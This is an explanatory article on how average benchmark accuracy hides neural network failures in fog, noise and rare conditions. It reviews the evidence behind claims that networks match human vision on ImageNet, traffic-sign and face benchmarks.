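# Neural network perception in rare and degraded conditions, and what average benchmark accuracy says about it

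## What an average accuracy score measures

Perception is the step in which a machine that acts on camera images turns them into a description of the scene, such as a pedestrian ahead, a lorry in the next lane and a red light. Since about 2012, engineers have built this step mostly from neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that a training procedure sets from examples. Researchers compare networks on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images with known answers. The best known is ImageNet. In its yearly contest, programs sorted photographs from the web into 1,000 categories. By 2015, researchers had reported networks with lower error rates on ImageNet than a person's.

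A benchmark accuracy score is an average over whatever images the test contains. A high score does not by itself show that a network can be trusted with tasks that depend on sight, such as driving, because roads also have fog, low sun, darkness and objects that nobody photographed in advance.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network slides small blocks of numbers, called filters, over these grids. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by those in the image patch underneath and adds up the products. A large sum means the patch resembles the filter. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network whose first layer applies 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, to a 224-by-224 image. The network sets negative sums to zero,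 then keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which makes the result less sensitive to the exact position of an edge. This leaves 96 coarser grids of 55 by 55, to which the next layer applies its own filters. After five such layers, a few final layers combine the remaining values, and a function called softmax converts the totals into 1,000 probabilities that add up to one.

A training program sets the network's filters automatically. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters, all of which start at arbitrary values. For each labelled photograph, the training program measures how far the output probabilities are from the right answer, works out which way to move each parameter to shrink the gap, and moves them all slightly. Zeiler and Fergus went through 1.3 million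 images 70 times in this way, which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

They then looked for the image patterns that activated each filter. The second layer responds to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole keyboards and whole dogs. When they covered a dog's face with a grey square, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, so the network was locating the animal, not just responding to its surroundings. But one filter in the fifth layer responded to the grass behind the objects. Training strengthens any pattern that helps separate the categories in the training images, and it doesn't check whether the pattern will still be detectable in fog. The softmax probabilities also sum to one whatever the input, so even a uniformly grey frame gets a most probable label.

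### Where the test images come from

A network could memorise its training images, so researchers test it on different ones. The ImageNet contest supplied 1.3 million images for training, 50,000 for validation (tuning and checking during development) and 100,000 for the final test, whose labels the organisers withheld. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which gives these figures, also defines the contest's two measures. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first guess, the label it gives the highest probability, is wrong. Top-5 error is the share for which the correct label is not among its first five guesses. If a photograph is labelled "trailer truck" and the network ranks "moving van" first and "trailer truck" second, the image counts towards the top-1 error but not the top-5 error. The contest ranked entries mainly by top-5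 error. Benchmark accuracy is the complement of error, the share of test images that the network labels correctly.

All three sets came from one collection process. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) points out that most widely used datasets are built this way, with training and test images drawn from the same distribution, that is, the same mix of places, cameras, seasons and subjects. A good test score is therefore evidence of how well the network handles new images *of the kind it was trained on*. Researchers call a difference between the training images and the images in use a distribution shift, and they call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution. Both terms are relative to a particular training set, so snow is out-of-distribution for a network trained on images from Phoenix but not for one trained on images from Oslo.

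### Degraded, rare, novel and adversarial inputs

People often run together several kinds of difficult input under the name "edge cases", and the confusion matters because the remedies differ.

A *degraded* input, such as an image of a road in fog, has lost information before it reaches the network. Even if fog is common and the training set includes thousands of foggy images, a grey coat still contrasts less with a grey road than it would on a clear day. A *rare* input makes up a very small share of what the camera records, whether or not the image is clear. An overturned lorry in full sunshine is as sharp as any photograph in the training set, but very few of those photographs show one. A *novel* input is of a kind absent from training, such as a kangaroo for a network trained only on Swedish roads. Koh and colleagues separate rare from novel inputs in their benchmark, treating test conditions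 that never occur in training as one problem and those that occur in different proportions in training and testing as another, though they concede that the distinction is less clear when a condition appears in training only a handful of times.

An *adversarial* input is one that an opponent has designed to make a network err. For example, someone might put a few small stickers on a stop sign so that the network labels it a speed limit, while any driver still reads "stop". *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines the term using a small region around an image within which the correct label should stay the same. An adversarial example is a point in that region to which the network gives a different label. How often such signs appear by chance in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to the danger,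 because attackers search for inputs that the network mislabels.

The kinds overlap, of course. A kangaroo at night in fog is novel, rare and degraded at once.

### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose every test image falls under exactly one condition (clear day, fog, night and so on, with "fog at night" as a condition of its own). Then

average accuracy = sum over conditions of (share of condition × accuracy in it).

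Suppose 0.1% of the images in a test are foggy, and a network labels 99% of the others correctly. If it labels half of the foggy images correctly, its average accuracy is 0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.50 ≈ 98.95%. If it labels none of them correctly, its average is 98.90%, which is 0.05 percentage points lower. A network that was also 99% accurate on foggy images would average 99%, about 0.1 percentage points more than the one that fails on all of them.

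Ranking networks by average accuracy can put the worse one first. If 0.1% of test images show fog and the rest are clear, a network that scores 99.1% on clear images and zero on foggy ones averages 99.0009%, slightly higher than a network that scores 99% on both.

The errors in one condition can't outnumber the errors in the whole test, so a condition's error rate is at most the average error rate divided by the condition's share of the test. If the average error rate is 1%, a condition that makes up a fifth of the test can have an error rate of at most 5%. With the same average, the network could get every example wrong in a condition that makes up less than 1% of the test.

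The share of 0.1% is close to what real datasets contain. In BDD100K, a widely used set of 100,000 labelled driving images, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) counted 13 foggy images among the 10,000 for validation and 130 among the 69,863 for training, as reported in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), a study of driving in bad weather, left natural fog out of its BDD100K tests on the grounds that 13 images were too few to be representative.

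Average accuracy also gives little weight to a type of answer that is rarely correct. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested models that judge from camera images whether a robot arm's task has gone wrong. RoboBrain2.5 classified 100% of the normal states correctly but only 1.6% of the failures, while GPT-5.5 classified 91.2% and 52.8% correctly. If we assume that one state in a hundred is a failure, RoboBrain2.5 would average 99.0% and GPT-5.5 90.8%, even though RoboBrain2.5 misses almost every failure.

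Averages are still useful, and reliability engineers use one themselves. Dong and colleagues express reliability as the probability of misclassification per random input, which is one minus an average accuracy. They insist that this average be weighted by the *operational profile*, a description of how often the system will meet each kind of input in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) does this by dividing the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimating how reliably the network labels each cell, and weighting the cells by their frequency in operation. A benchmark's weights depend instead on which images its creators collected. If the network in the fog example were moved to a coast where a tenth of all driving is in fog, its average accuracy would fall from 98.95% to 94.1% without any change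 in the network.

Makers of automated vehicles can also change the weight given to each driving condition by declaring an *operational design domain*, the set of roads, weather, light and speeds in which they intend the system to work. If the domain excludes fog, fog gets a weight of zero, and the lack of fog in the benchmark does no harm, provided the vehicle reliably stays out of fog or detects when it has entered it.

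Most road systems use detectors, which draw boxes around objects and attach a confidence score to each. An engineer picks a threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it. With a lower threshold, the system finds more pedestrians but raises more false alarms. Becker and colleagues ran one person detector on photographs with 17 artificial degradations, including blur, noise and weather effects. They found that the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms fell from about 0.27 on clear images to about 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones. A detector's accuracy in fog therefore also depends on the threshold, which engineers usually choose on clear images.

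### Images, encounters and costs

Accuracy per image is the chance that the network is right about an image drawn at random from the test. For a pedestrian crossing the road in fog, what matters is the failure rate per exposure, which is the number of failures divided by the number of times the condition was met. In the example this rate is one in two, and adding sunny images to the test doesn't change it.

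Counting by exposure also changes the unit from a single frame to an encounter with a pedestrian, which spans many frames. Errors within an encounter tend to cluster because the same coat appears against the same background from one frame to the next. A camera that records 30 frames a second and films 100 pedestrians for three seconds each produces 9,000 frames. If the network gets 90 of them wrong, its accuracy is 99%, however those errors are distributed. Software that tracks objects over time can bridge every gap if the errors are spread out at about one per pedestrian, but if all 90 involve the same person, the car never detects that person.

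An average accuracy score also doesn't reflect how serious the errors are. Top-1 error counts confusing two breeds of terrier the same as labelling a cyclist as a shrub. The usual detection measures are not much better. They are precision (the share of reported objects that are real), recall (the share of real objects that the detector reports) and the F1 score, which combines them. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety-weighted metric, criticises these measures for leaving out safety relevance. A system that scores well on them can therefore still make the misdetection that causes a severe accident. Missing a pedestrian 80 metres away on the far pavement lowers recall by the same amount as missing one 8 metres away in the lane.

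Several groups have tried to weight the errors. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) grades each error by the manoeuvre it would force on the car. On its braking scale, an error counts as safe if it would require braking below 2 metres per second squared, and as imminent danger above 6, which is about the hardest that ordinary cars brake on a wet road. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) instead changes the sample, picking test frames by their risk. Its selection turned up missed pedestrians more often than the baseline selections did, but it still included few night and glare frames, and a sample chosen for its dangers cannot also give an unbiased estimate of general performance. Someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cyclist, and plain accuracy counts the two errors equally by default.

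### The inference from parity to safety

The argument from human-level benchmark scores to safe perception seldom appears in full. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. Networks equal people on the benchmark.
2. The parity holds on degraded images.
3. A higher average means better performance in new conditions.
4. The test contains enough rare cases to reveal failures.
5. Something catches the remaining errors before they do harm.

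Only the first claim is about the benchmark score itself, and it could be true even if the other four are false. The second is an empirical claim about people as much as about networks, because people also do badly in fog, and failing where every human driver fails does not make a network a worse driver than a person. The third would make the average useful even when the test lacks the condition of interest. If networks that are more accurate in clear weather are also more accurate in fog, a buyer can pick the better network without a single foggy picture. But even if the ranking is dependable, every network on the list could be unfit for fog. The fourth depends on a count, and the formula already shows that the average cannot replace it.

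The fifth premise is more important than its position suggests, because a car that always recognised when its vision was failing, and slowed down in time, could tolerate a good deal of trouble with premises two to four. A classification benchmark provides no evidence for the fifth premise, since the test ends when the network produces its label.

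## Claims that networks match or exceed human accuracy

To check whether networks match people on a benchmark, researchers need an error rate for each. A program can easily label 100,000 photographs, but no person has labelled that many from a list of 1,000 categories, so researchers measure the human error rate on fewer photographs. That rate depends on who took part, how long they practised and what they saw on the screen.

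### The source of the 5.1% figure

Most claims about ImageNet rest on a human top-5 error of 5.1%. The contest's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, reported this figure in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). They built a web page that showed one test photograph next to a list of all 1,000 categories, each illustrated with 13 training images. The annotator clicked on five categories to match the top-5 measure.

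Untrained people found labelling ImageNet images extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know that the right category existed. The organisers therefore relied on two people who had practised. One practised on 500 images and then got 5.1% of 1,500 test images wrong. The other practised on 100 images and got 12.0% of 258 wrong. They averaged about one image a minute, but some dog breeds took several minutes of concentrated effort. Andrej Karpathy, one of the paper's authors, writes on his website that he had to learn a lot about dog breeds to do the labelling.

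The human benchmark is therefore one person's score on 1.5% of the test set. The network GoogLeNet won the 2014 contest with an error of 6.7%, and it would already have been far ahead of the human benchmark if the organisers had used the 12.0% figure. On the 1,500 images, GoogLeNet's error was 6.8%, so the better-trained annotator beat it by 1.7 percentage points. The organisers calculated that a lead that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the two were equally accurate.

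Russakovsky and colleagues also examined the errors by hand. The annotator made about 76 and GoogLeNet about 102. The annotator confused similar animals 28 times, and GoogLeNet did so 7 times. GoogLeNet made 22 errors on objects that were small or thin, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand, while the annotator made none. Another 13 of GoogLeNet's errors were on photographs with filters that altered the contrast or colours. The annotator made only one error on a filtered image, and the organisers didn't think the filter had caused it. Photo filters degrade an image only mildly, but the network and the annotator already differed on filtered images in 2014.

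### The networks that passed it

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the full test set and claimed the first published result better than a human's. The margin over the human error rate of 5.1% was 0.16 percentage points, or two to three images in a sample of 1,500. The organisers had found about five wrongly labelled images in that sample. Sampling error is larger still, since the 95% confidence interval for the human error rate, measured on 1,500 images, is roughly 4.0% to 6.2%.

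The 4.94% also came from combining the outputs of six networks. The best single network had an error of 5.71%, worse than the annotator's. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) reported 4.82% in the same month, also with six networks, and said this exceeded the estimated accuracy of "human raters", although that estimate came from one annotator. Combining people's answers also reduces error. Of 204 images that both annotators labelled, they both got only 2.4% wrong, while GoogLeNet got 4.9% wrong. The 2.4% is a generous estimate, because it counts an image as correct if either annotator got it right, and nobody would know in advance which of them to believe.

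The evidence became much stronger in December 2015 with ResNet, a network of up to 152 layers described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Six combined networks had a test error of 3.57%. This is lower than the annotator's error by more than sampling error can explain, so ResNet beat this annotator at this task. The best single network had an error of 4.49% on the validation images.

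ResNet had an advantage over the human annotator that has little to do with sight. The annotator made 18 errors by not considering the right category, and about 4 more because the 13 example pictures didn't show how much a category varies. (If every picture of a Kelpie shows a black dog, a person may rule out a brown one.) A network has an output for each of the 1,000 categories, so it can't overlook one, and it has trained on more than a thousand pictures of each. Without those errors, the annotator would have misclassified about 54 of 1,500 pictures, or 3.6%, almost exactly ResNet's rate.

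Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases trivial for people. Their networks' average top-5 error was 4.94%, but it varied widely by category. The networks made no top-5 errors in 113 categories, but they got 49% of the letter openers wrong, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants.

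### Traffic signs

The claim about traffic signs is older and more relevant to driving. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which they made to test whether a program can name the type of sign in an image. They cut the images, which cover 43 types of sign, from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010.

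The researchers measured human accuracy in two ways. First, 32 people labelled 400 randomly chosen test images each, so that every image went to one person. The participants saw the cropped sign at its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast, and clicked on one of 43 buttons. Their average accuracy was 98.84%, which the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Results* page still lists as human performance. Second, the researchers tested eight people on 500 images and had the best one label all 12,630 test images, which that person did with 99.22% accuracy.

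*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported that a committee of 25 convolutional networks, with their outputs averaged, outperformed humans "by a factor of two". The committee's accuracy was 99.46%, an error of 0.54%. The claim is correct when the comparison is with the average of the 32 people, whose error was 1.16%. The committee's error was only 0.24 percentage points lower than the selected person's, a difference of about 30 images.

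The benchmark includes 30 images of each physical sign, taken as the car drove towards it, so the 12,630 test images show only 421 different signs. The makers put all the images of a sign in either the training set or the test set, so no network saw a test sign in training. But images of the same sign aren't independent trials, and one or two badly faded signs could account for most of the lead over the selected person.

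As with ImageNet, the result depended on combining networks. The next best network on the institute's leaderboard from the 2011 competition scored 98.31%, below the human average. *MicronNet* (2018) lists a network by Cireşan's group with 1.54 million parameters and an accuracy of 98.5%. The committee has 38.5 million parameters, exactly 25 times as many, so the smaller network is presumably one of its members.

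The best entry on the leaderboard now scores 99.71%, or about 37 errors, which is well above both human results. Networks have therefore been more accurate than the people tested on cropped daytime signs. Drivers have a different task, since they must first notice the sign, but they also see it get larger over several seconds, on a road where some signs are more likely than others. Stallkamp and colleagues mention this context.

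Cireşan and colleagues' committee of networks tended to assign low probabilities to the answers it got wrong. When they set aside the 6.67% of images with the least confident answers, only one error remained. This is encouraging for catching a network's remaining errors, but the test images came from the same camera and the same daytime drives as the training images.

### Faces

Labeled Faces in the Wild is a collection of news photographs. Its standard test is to decide, for each of 6,000 pairs of photographs, whether both show the same person. In *DeepFace* (2014), Taigman, Yang and colleagues at Facebook reported 97.35% accuracy for a network trained on about four million photographs of other people. They compared it with a human accuracy of 97.53%, which is 0.18 percentage points higher, or about 11 more pairs judged correctly.

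The human figure came from *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (2009), for which Kumar, Berg and colleagues paid online workers to judge the pairs. People scored 99.20% on the original photographs and 97.53% on photographs cropped tightly around the face. The 97.53% score became the human baseline. When the researchers covered the face and left only the surroundings, people still scored 94.27%.

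Cropping is reasonable for comparing face recognition alone, since it removes hair, clothes and background, which a network trained on faces doesn't use. But it also removes much of what people use to recognise someone. DeepFace made more than three times as many errors as people who saw the uncropped photographs. The 94.27% also suggests that the test partly measures something other than face recognition, probably because photographs of the same person often come from similar events.

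Networks soon passed the higher baseline as well. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin reported 99.63% accuracy in *FaceNet* (2015). But the collection includes only faces that an older automatic detector had found, so it contains few that are turned away, covered or badly lit. Both humans and networks were therefore tested on few images with the conditions that matter most for a camera at night.

### Errors in the answer key

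These comparisons all assume that the official labels are right. On ImageNet they are often wrong or incomplete, which can help either side.

The problem began with how the labels were made. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that ImageNet's annotators never chose among the 1,000 categories. They saw a photograph with one automatically proposed label and said whether it fitted. If a photograph shows a desk with a laptop and a mug on it, an annotator would accept either "desk" or "laptop". More than a fifth of the images contain objects from several categories, but each image has only one label.

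When an image has more than one correct label, top-1 scoring makes networks look worse than they are, because a network that correctly answers "laptop" gets no credit if the image is labelled as something else. Top-5 scoring can make networks look better than they are. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a network can list all five for any photograph of a turtle and be marked correct without being able to tell them apart.

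Giving each image only one label can also favour networks over people. One validation photograph shows a bride and groom in front of a fence, and its official label is "picket fence". A person has no reason to name the fence. A network trained on 1.3 million images from the same collection process can learn which of several objects tends to be labelled, and this raises its score without improving its perception.

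Wrong labels are more common than the organisers thought. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that about 0.3% of the labels were wrong. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick had ecologists check the 13,450 validation images of wild animals, which make up 27% of the set. The ecologists found that 12% were mislabelled, and more than 90% in some categories. These errors alone affect about 3.2% of the whole validation set. That is close to ResNet's total top-5 error, although a network can still be marked correct on a mislabelled image if the wrong label is among its five guesses. When a mistake runs through a whole category, the training images probably contain it too, and the scoring then favours a network that has learned the wrong name over a zoologist who gives the right one.

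In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabeled ImageNet's validation images with a more careful procedure to test how flaws in the original labels affect comparisons between networks. Recent networks' gains were much smaller on the new labels, so part of the apparent progress had come from matching quirks of the original labels. Some networks also predicted the new labels better than the original labels did. The original labels are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether such a network has passed a person by a fraction of a percentage point. Beyer and colleagues nevertheless concluded that ImageNet with corrected labels remains a strong benchmark.

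The dog breed labels are mostly reliable, because many come from descriptions that the dogs' owners wrote, but the number of breeds distorts the average. Breeds make up 118 of the benchmark's 1,000 categories, so a skill that few people have gets about 12% of the weight. That skill should get no weight when judging a car's perception.

### Five trained labelers

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) reports the most careful comparison of human and network accuracy on ImageNet. The study took a year and began with a correction of the dataset's labels.

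Shankar and colleagues took 20,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and 20,683 from ImageNetV2, a second test set that four of them had collected earlier by closely following the original procedure. They gathered the top answer of 72 networks for each image, which produced 182,597 distinct image-and-answer pairs, and three of them judged each pair correct or incorrect. This allowed an image to have several correct labels, as 18.2% of the validation images did. Their score, *multi-label accuracy*, allows one guess per image and counts it as correct if it matches any correct label. The typical network scored 8.9 percentage points higher on this measure than on top-1 accuracy, and 7.4 points lower than on top-5 accuracy.

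Five of the paper's co-authors then trained for the test. They practised on separate images with immediate feedback, and drilled themselves on groups such as terriers, monkeys and stingrays. They wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. For the test, each labelled 1,000 images from the original set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, mixed together. They could refer to the guide and to 100 example pictures per category. The median time per image was 26 seconds, although some images took as long as 40 minutes.

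The table gives multi-label accuracy in per cent. "Objects" means the 590 categories of inanimate things.

| Participant | All, original | All, ImageNetV2 | Objects, original | Objects, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
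| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the original images, the best network, FixRes, falls in the middle of the human range. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, although FixRes still differs significantly from the best person in a paired test (p = 0.037). Networks therefore began to roughly match people on ImageNet around 2020. The first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared in early 2015, when, according to Shankar and colleagues, networks were 3 to 9 percentage points less accurate than their five labelers.

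Every person classified objects more accurately than every network. The best person was about 4 percentage points ahead of the best network on the original images, and on ImageNetV2 was 10 points ahead according to the abstract and 11 according to the text. The dog categories had obscured much of this lead in the overall results. Leaving them out raised the people's accuracy on the original images by 1.9 points on average, and FixRes's by 0.6. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks got the same 27 images wrong, 19 of them of objects, including a cup and a nail. Only two images were in both groups.

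The other main result is that the three networks in the table lost between 5.3 and 8.4 points from the original images to ImageNetV2, while none of the five people changed by as much as one point. Person C did slightly better on the new images. FixRes lost 5.9 points even though its developers had trained it on a billion photographs from Instagram. People and networks with almost equal averages therefore differed on clear, ordinary photographs collected in nearly the same way as the originals.

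The study's weaknesses are that its five participants were researchers who had spent months on ImageNet's categories, so they weren't typical people, and that they wrote the labels used to score them. To limit bias, persons A, B and C, who had prepared the first set of labels, stayed away from the images for six months, and D and E first saw the test images during the test. In a final review of the labels, the five mixed the networks' answers with their own and could not look up what they had answered. Such bias might raise all the human scores a little, but it doesn't easily explain why people kept their accuracy on the second test set when the networks did not.

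Time is a bigger problem for applying the result to driving. A median of 26 seconds with a reference guide is a fair test of what people can recognise, but a driver may have only half a second. The labelers were more accurate on images they typically labelled within a minute than on the full set, which shows that those images were easier but doesn't show how accurate the labelers would have been at a glance.

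### ImageNet since 2020

Networks kept improving on the original test, and Yu, Wang and colleagues reported a top-1 accuracy of 91.0% in *CoCa* (2022). Published scores appear to have stayed close to that level into 2026. The audits found label errors so common that another half a point of top-1 accuracy would be hard to interpret. The 91.0% also can't be compared with Person E's 97.3%, because top-1 scoring rejects correct answers that multi-label scoring accepts.

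Nobody seems to have repeated the five-person test with networks from 2025 or 2026. FixRes was already within two points of the best person, so a current network may well be more accurate than that person on the original images. Even then, it might not be more accurate on objects, or keep its accuracy on ImageNetV2 as people did.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, still gives about 5% as the error of "a trained human" and calls ResNet the first network to beat it. ResNet was the first winner of the yearly contest to beat that figure, but He and colleagues had published a network with 4.94% error ten months earlier. The textbook also records that the contest dropped its classification track after 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%. The 5% figure is one person's error after practicing on 500 images, though a reader could easily take it for a property of human eyesight.

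### Three meanings of "human-level"

The word "human-level" covers at least three claims, and benchmark reports usually support only the weakest.

A claim that a network matches human accuracy can mean that it has the same average as a person on some test. Shankar and colleagues' results show that such a network may still be worse than the person at recognising objects. Person A scored 91.9% on the original images, below both AdvProp and FixRes, but 97.0% on objects alone, above both. Choosing between Person A and FixRes by overall average would therefore favour FixRes, even though it is worse at recognising objects, which is most of what a camera on a car has to do.

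"Human-level" can also mean *the same accuracy in every condition*, on small objects as well as large ones and in fog as well as sunshine. This claim is much stronger, because it implies that the averages match however the conditions are weighted. A network that met this standard would still match people after moving from a sunny city to a foggy coast. None of the benchmarks above tests the claim fully, because their makers collected mostly clear pictures and reported one overall figure for people. The results that do exist for particular conditions are evidence against it. For example, GoogLeNet made 22 errors on small and thin objects, while the annotator made none. Inferring safety from parity requires this kind of parity, at least in the conditions in which the car will drive.

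The strongest claim is that networks make the same kinds of error as people. Equal accuracy does not establish this, because two observers can each fail on 5% of foggy images without ever failing on the same one. Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, compared the errors of people and networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten categories. Sixty students labelled 1,000 images each, so six people saw each test image. Their accuracy averaged 93.91%, while the best network scored 96.96%. But the networks made mistakes on a group of images that people found extremely easy, and did better than people on some that people found hard.

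The ImageNet annotator's errors partly overlapped with GoogLeNet's. Both failed on 30 of the 1,500 images. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about five, so some pictures, including those with wrong labels, were hard for both. The person alone failed on about 46 other images, and the network alone failed on about 72.

A network could make different errors from human drivers, and fewer of them, and still be safe. But people build roads, signs and driving tests around the mistakes that human drivers make, and other road users anticipate those mistakes. A pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit road knows that drivers may not see her. She has no reason to expect that a car's network may miss her in full daylight because she is carrying a ladder.

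## People and convolutional networks on the same degraded images

The second premise is that a network that matches people on clear images also matches them on degraded ones. People also do worse in fog and noise, so a proper test gives people and networks the same degraded images. In 2017 and 2018, two research groups ran such tests on convolutional networks from the families on which the ImageNet claims were based, including GoogLeNet and ResNet.

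### Dog breeds in noise and blur

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, compared 15 people recruited online with three networks on photographs of ten dog breeds from ImageNet, degraded with Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel value. They raised its standard deviation in five steps from 40 to 200, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 255. They went this high because people in preliminary trials were still accurate at 100. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and its standard deviation ranged from 2 to 10.

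The participants first studied 25 clear pictures of each breed, which they could consult again while answering. They had no time limit, and took a median of six seconds over each clear validation picture. They averaged 92.9% on those pictures. The researchers excluded one participant, who scored 8%. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and gave each a new final layer with ten outputs, which they trained on the same 250 pictures. They also continued training (fine-tuned) copies of each network on a mixture of clear and noisy pictures or of clear and blurred ones.

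People and networks were about equally accurate on clear pictures. People were far more accurate on degraded ones, and fine-tuning the networks narrowed the gap without closing it. Blur reduced people's accuracy faster than noise did, while noise was worse for the networks. Under heavy distortion, the networks without fine-tuning assigned most pictures to one or two breeds, and the networks' errors correlated only weakly with people's.

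The scoring may have exaggerated people's lead somewhat. Dodge and Karam showed each picture first at the strongest distortion, so that participants wouldn't recognise it from a clearer version, and showed a weaker distortion only after a wrong answer. A correct answer also counted as correct at all the weaker levels. They tested the networks in the same way, but under this procedure varied guesses score better than repeated ones. Someone who guesses at random each time has a 41% chance of a correct answer by the fifth level, whereas a network that always answers "dalmatian" is right about a tenth of the pictures however many tries it gets. This doesn't affect scores at the strongest level, where every picture gets exactly one answer.

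In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam repeated the comparison in a laboratory with eight people and easier categories, such as elephants and flamingos. They showed each image for 100 milliseconds, which is too short for an eye movement, and people still labelled 99.3% of the clear images correctly. On distorted images, networks trained only on clear images again did much worse than people, but the fine-tuned networks came close to people at most distortion levels and fell behind only at the strongest. The easy categories may explain part of that improvement. The researchers point out that colour alone might identify some of the animals, such as pink flamingos.

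### Twelve degradations

The larger study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), covers twelve kinds of degradation and 82,880 human answers, with five or six observers in most of the experiments. Each observer looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, then a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise for another 200. The patch, called a mask, is meant to interrupt the brain's further processing of the photograph. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as car, truck, bicycle, dog or bottle.

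The networks were GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Each network gives probabilities for 1,000 ImageNet categories, so the researchers added up the probabilities that belonged to each of the 16 broader categories. Every breed of dog, for example, counted towards "dog". The broader category with the highest total was the network's answer. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

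People and networks did about equally well on the two of the twelve manipulations that changed only the colours. People were more accurate on the other ten. Their lead was small for reduced contrast and for two manipulations of the image's frequency content. It was larger for noise, blur, rotation, high-pass filtering (which leaves only fine detail) and three versions of the eidolon distortion, which displaces parts of the picture so that it resembles something seen from the corner of the eye.

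*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, gives exact figures for noise. The researchers tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They converted each photograph to grey, reduced its contrast to 30% and added a random number between −w and w to every pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

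| Observer | No noise (w = 0) | Mild noise (w = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9 | 44.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7 | 34.0 |
| AlexNet | 70.0 | 19.3 |

VGG-16 was nine percentage points more accurate than people on images without noise, but 31 points less accurate with a little noise. People's accuracy fell to 45.6% at w = 0.35 and 16.8% at w = 0.6. VGG-16 had already fallen to about 17% at w = 0.19, under a third as much noise. Results were similar for eidolons. At a moderate distortion strength, people averaged 75.3% and the three networks 38.3%. People and networks had similar accuracy only when the distortion was negligible or so severe that both were at chance.

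The exception was low contrast, where VGG-16 did as well as people, though AlexNet and GoogLeNet did worse. To reduce contrast to a fraction c, the researchers replaced each pixel value x with cx + (1 − c)/2. At c = 0.05, black becomes 0.475 and white 0.525, so the whole picture is nearly the same grey, as in fog. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the type of degradation, and a single result for neural networks on degraded images would hide these differences.

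The networks' wrong answers also became less varied as the images got worse. At w = 0.35, AlexNet classified 92% of all images as "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 classified 62.5% as "dog". People continued to spread their answers over the 16 categories. The networks' most frequent answers changed from one distortion to another and didn't follow how common the categories were in training, which might be a sensible basis for guessing when there is no usable signal. For noise and eidolons, all three networks in the 2018 study became more certain again at some of the higher levels of distortion.

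Slight degradations can halve a network's accuracy. Swingler (2022), in *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms*, started with 590 photographs that ResNet-50 labelled correctly. Giving 8% of the pixels a random colour halved its accuracy, as did covering 3% of the picture with small black boxes. Inception v3's accuracy halved when 24% of the pixels were random. Swingler assumed that these changes would not trouble a person but did not test this on people.

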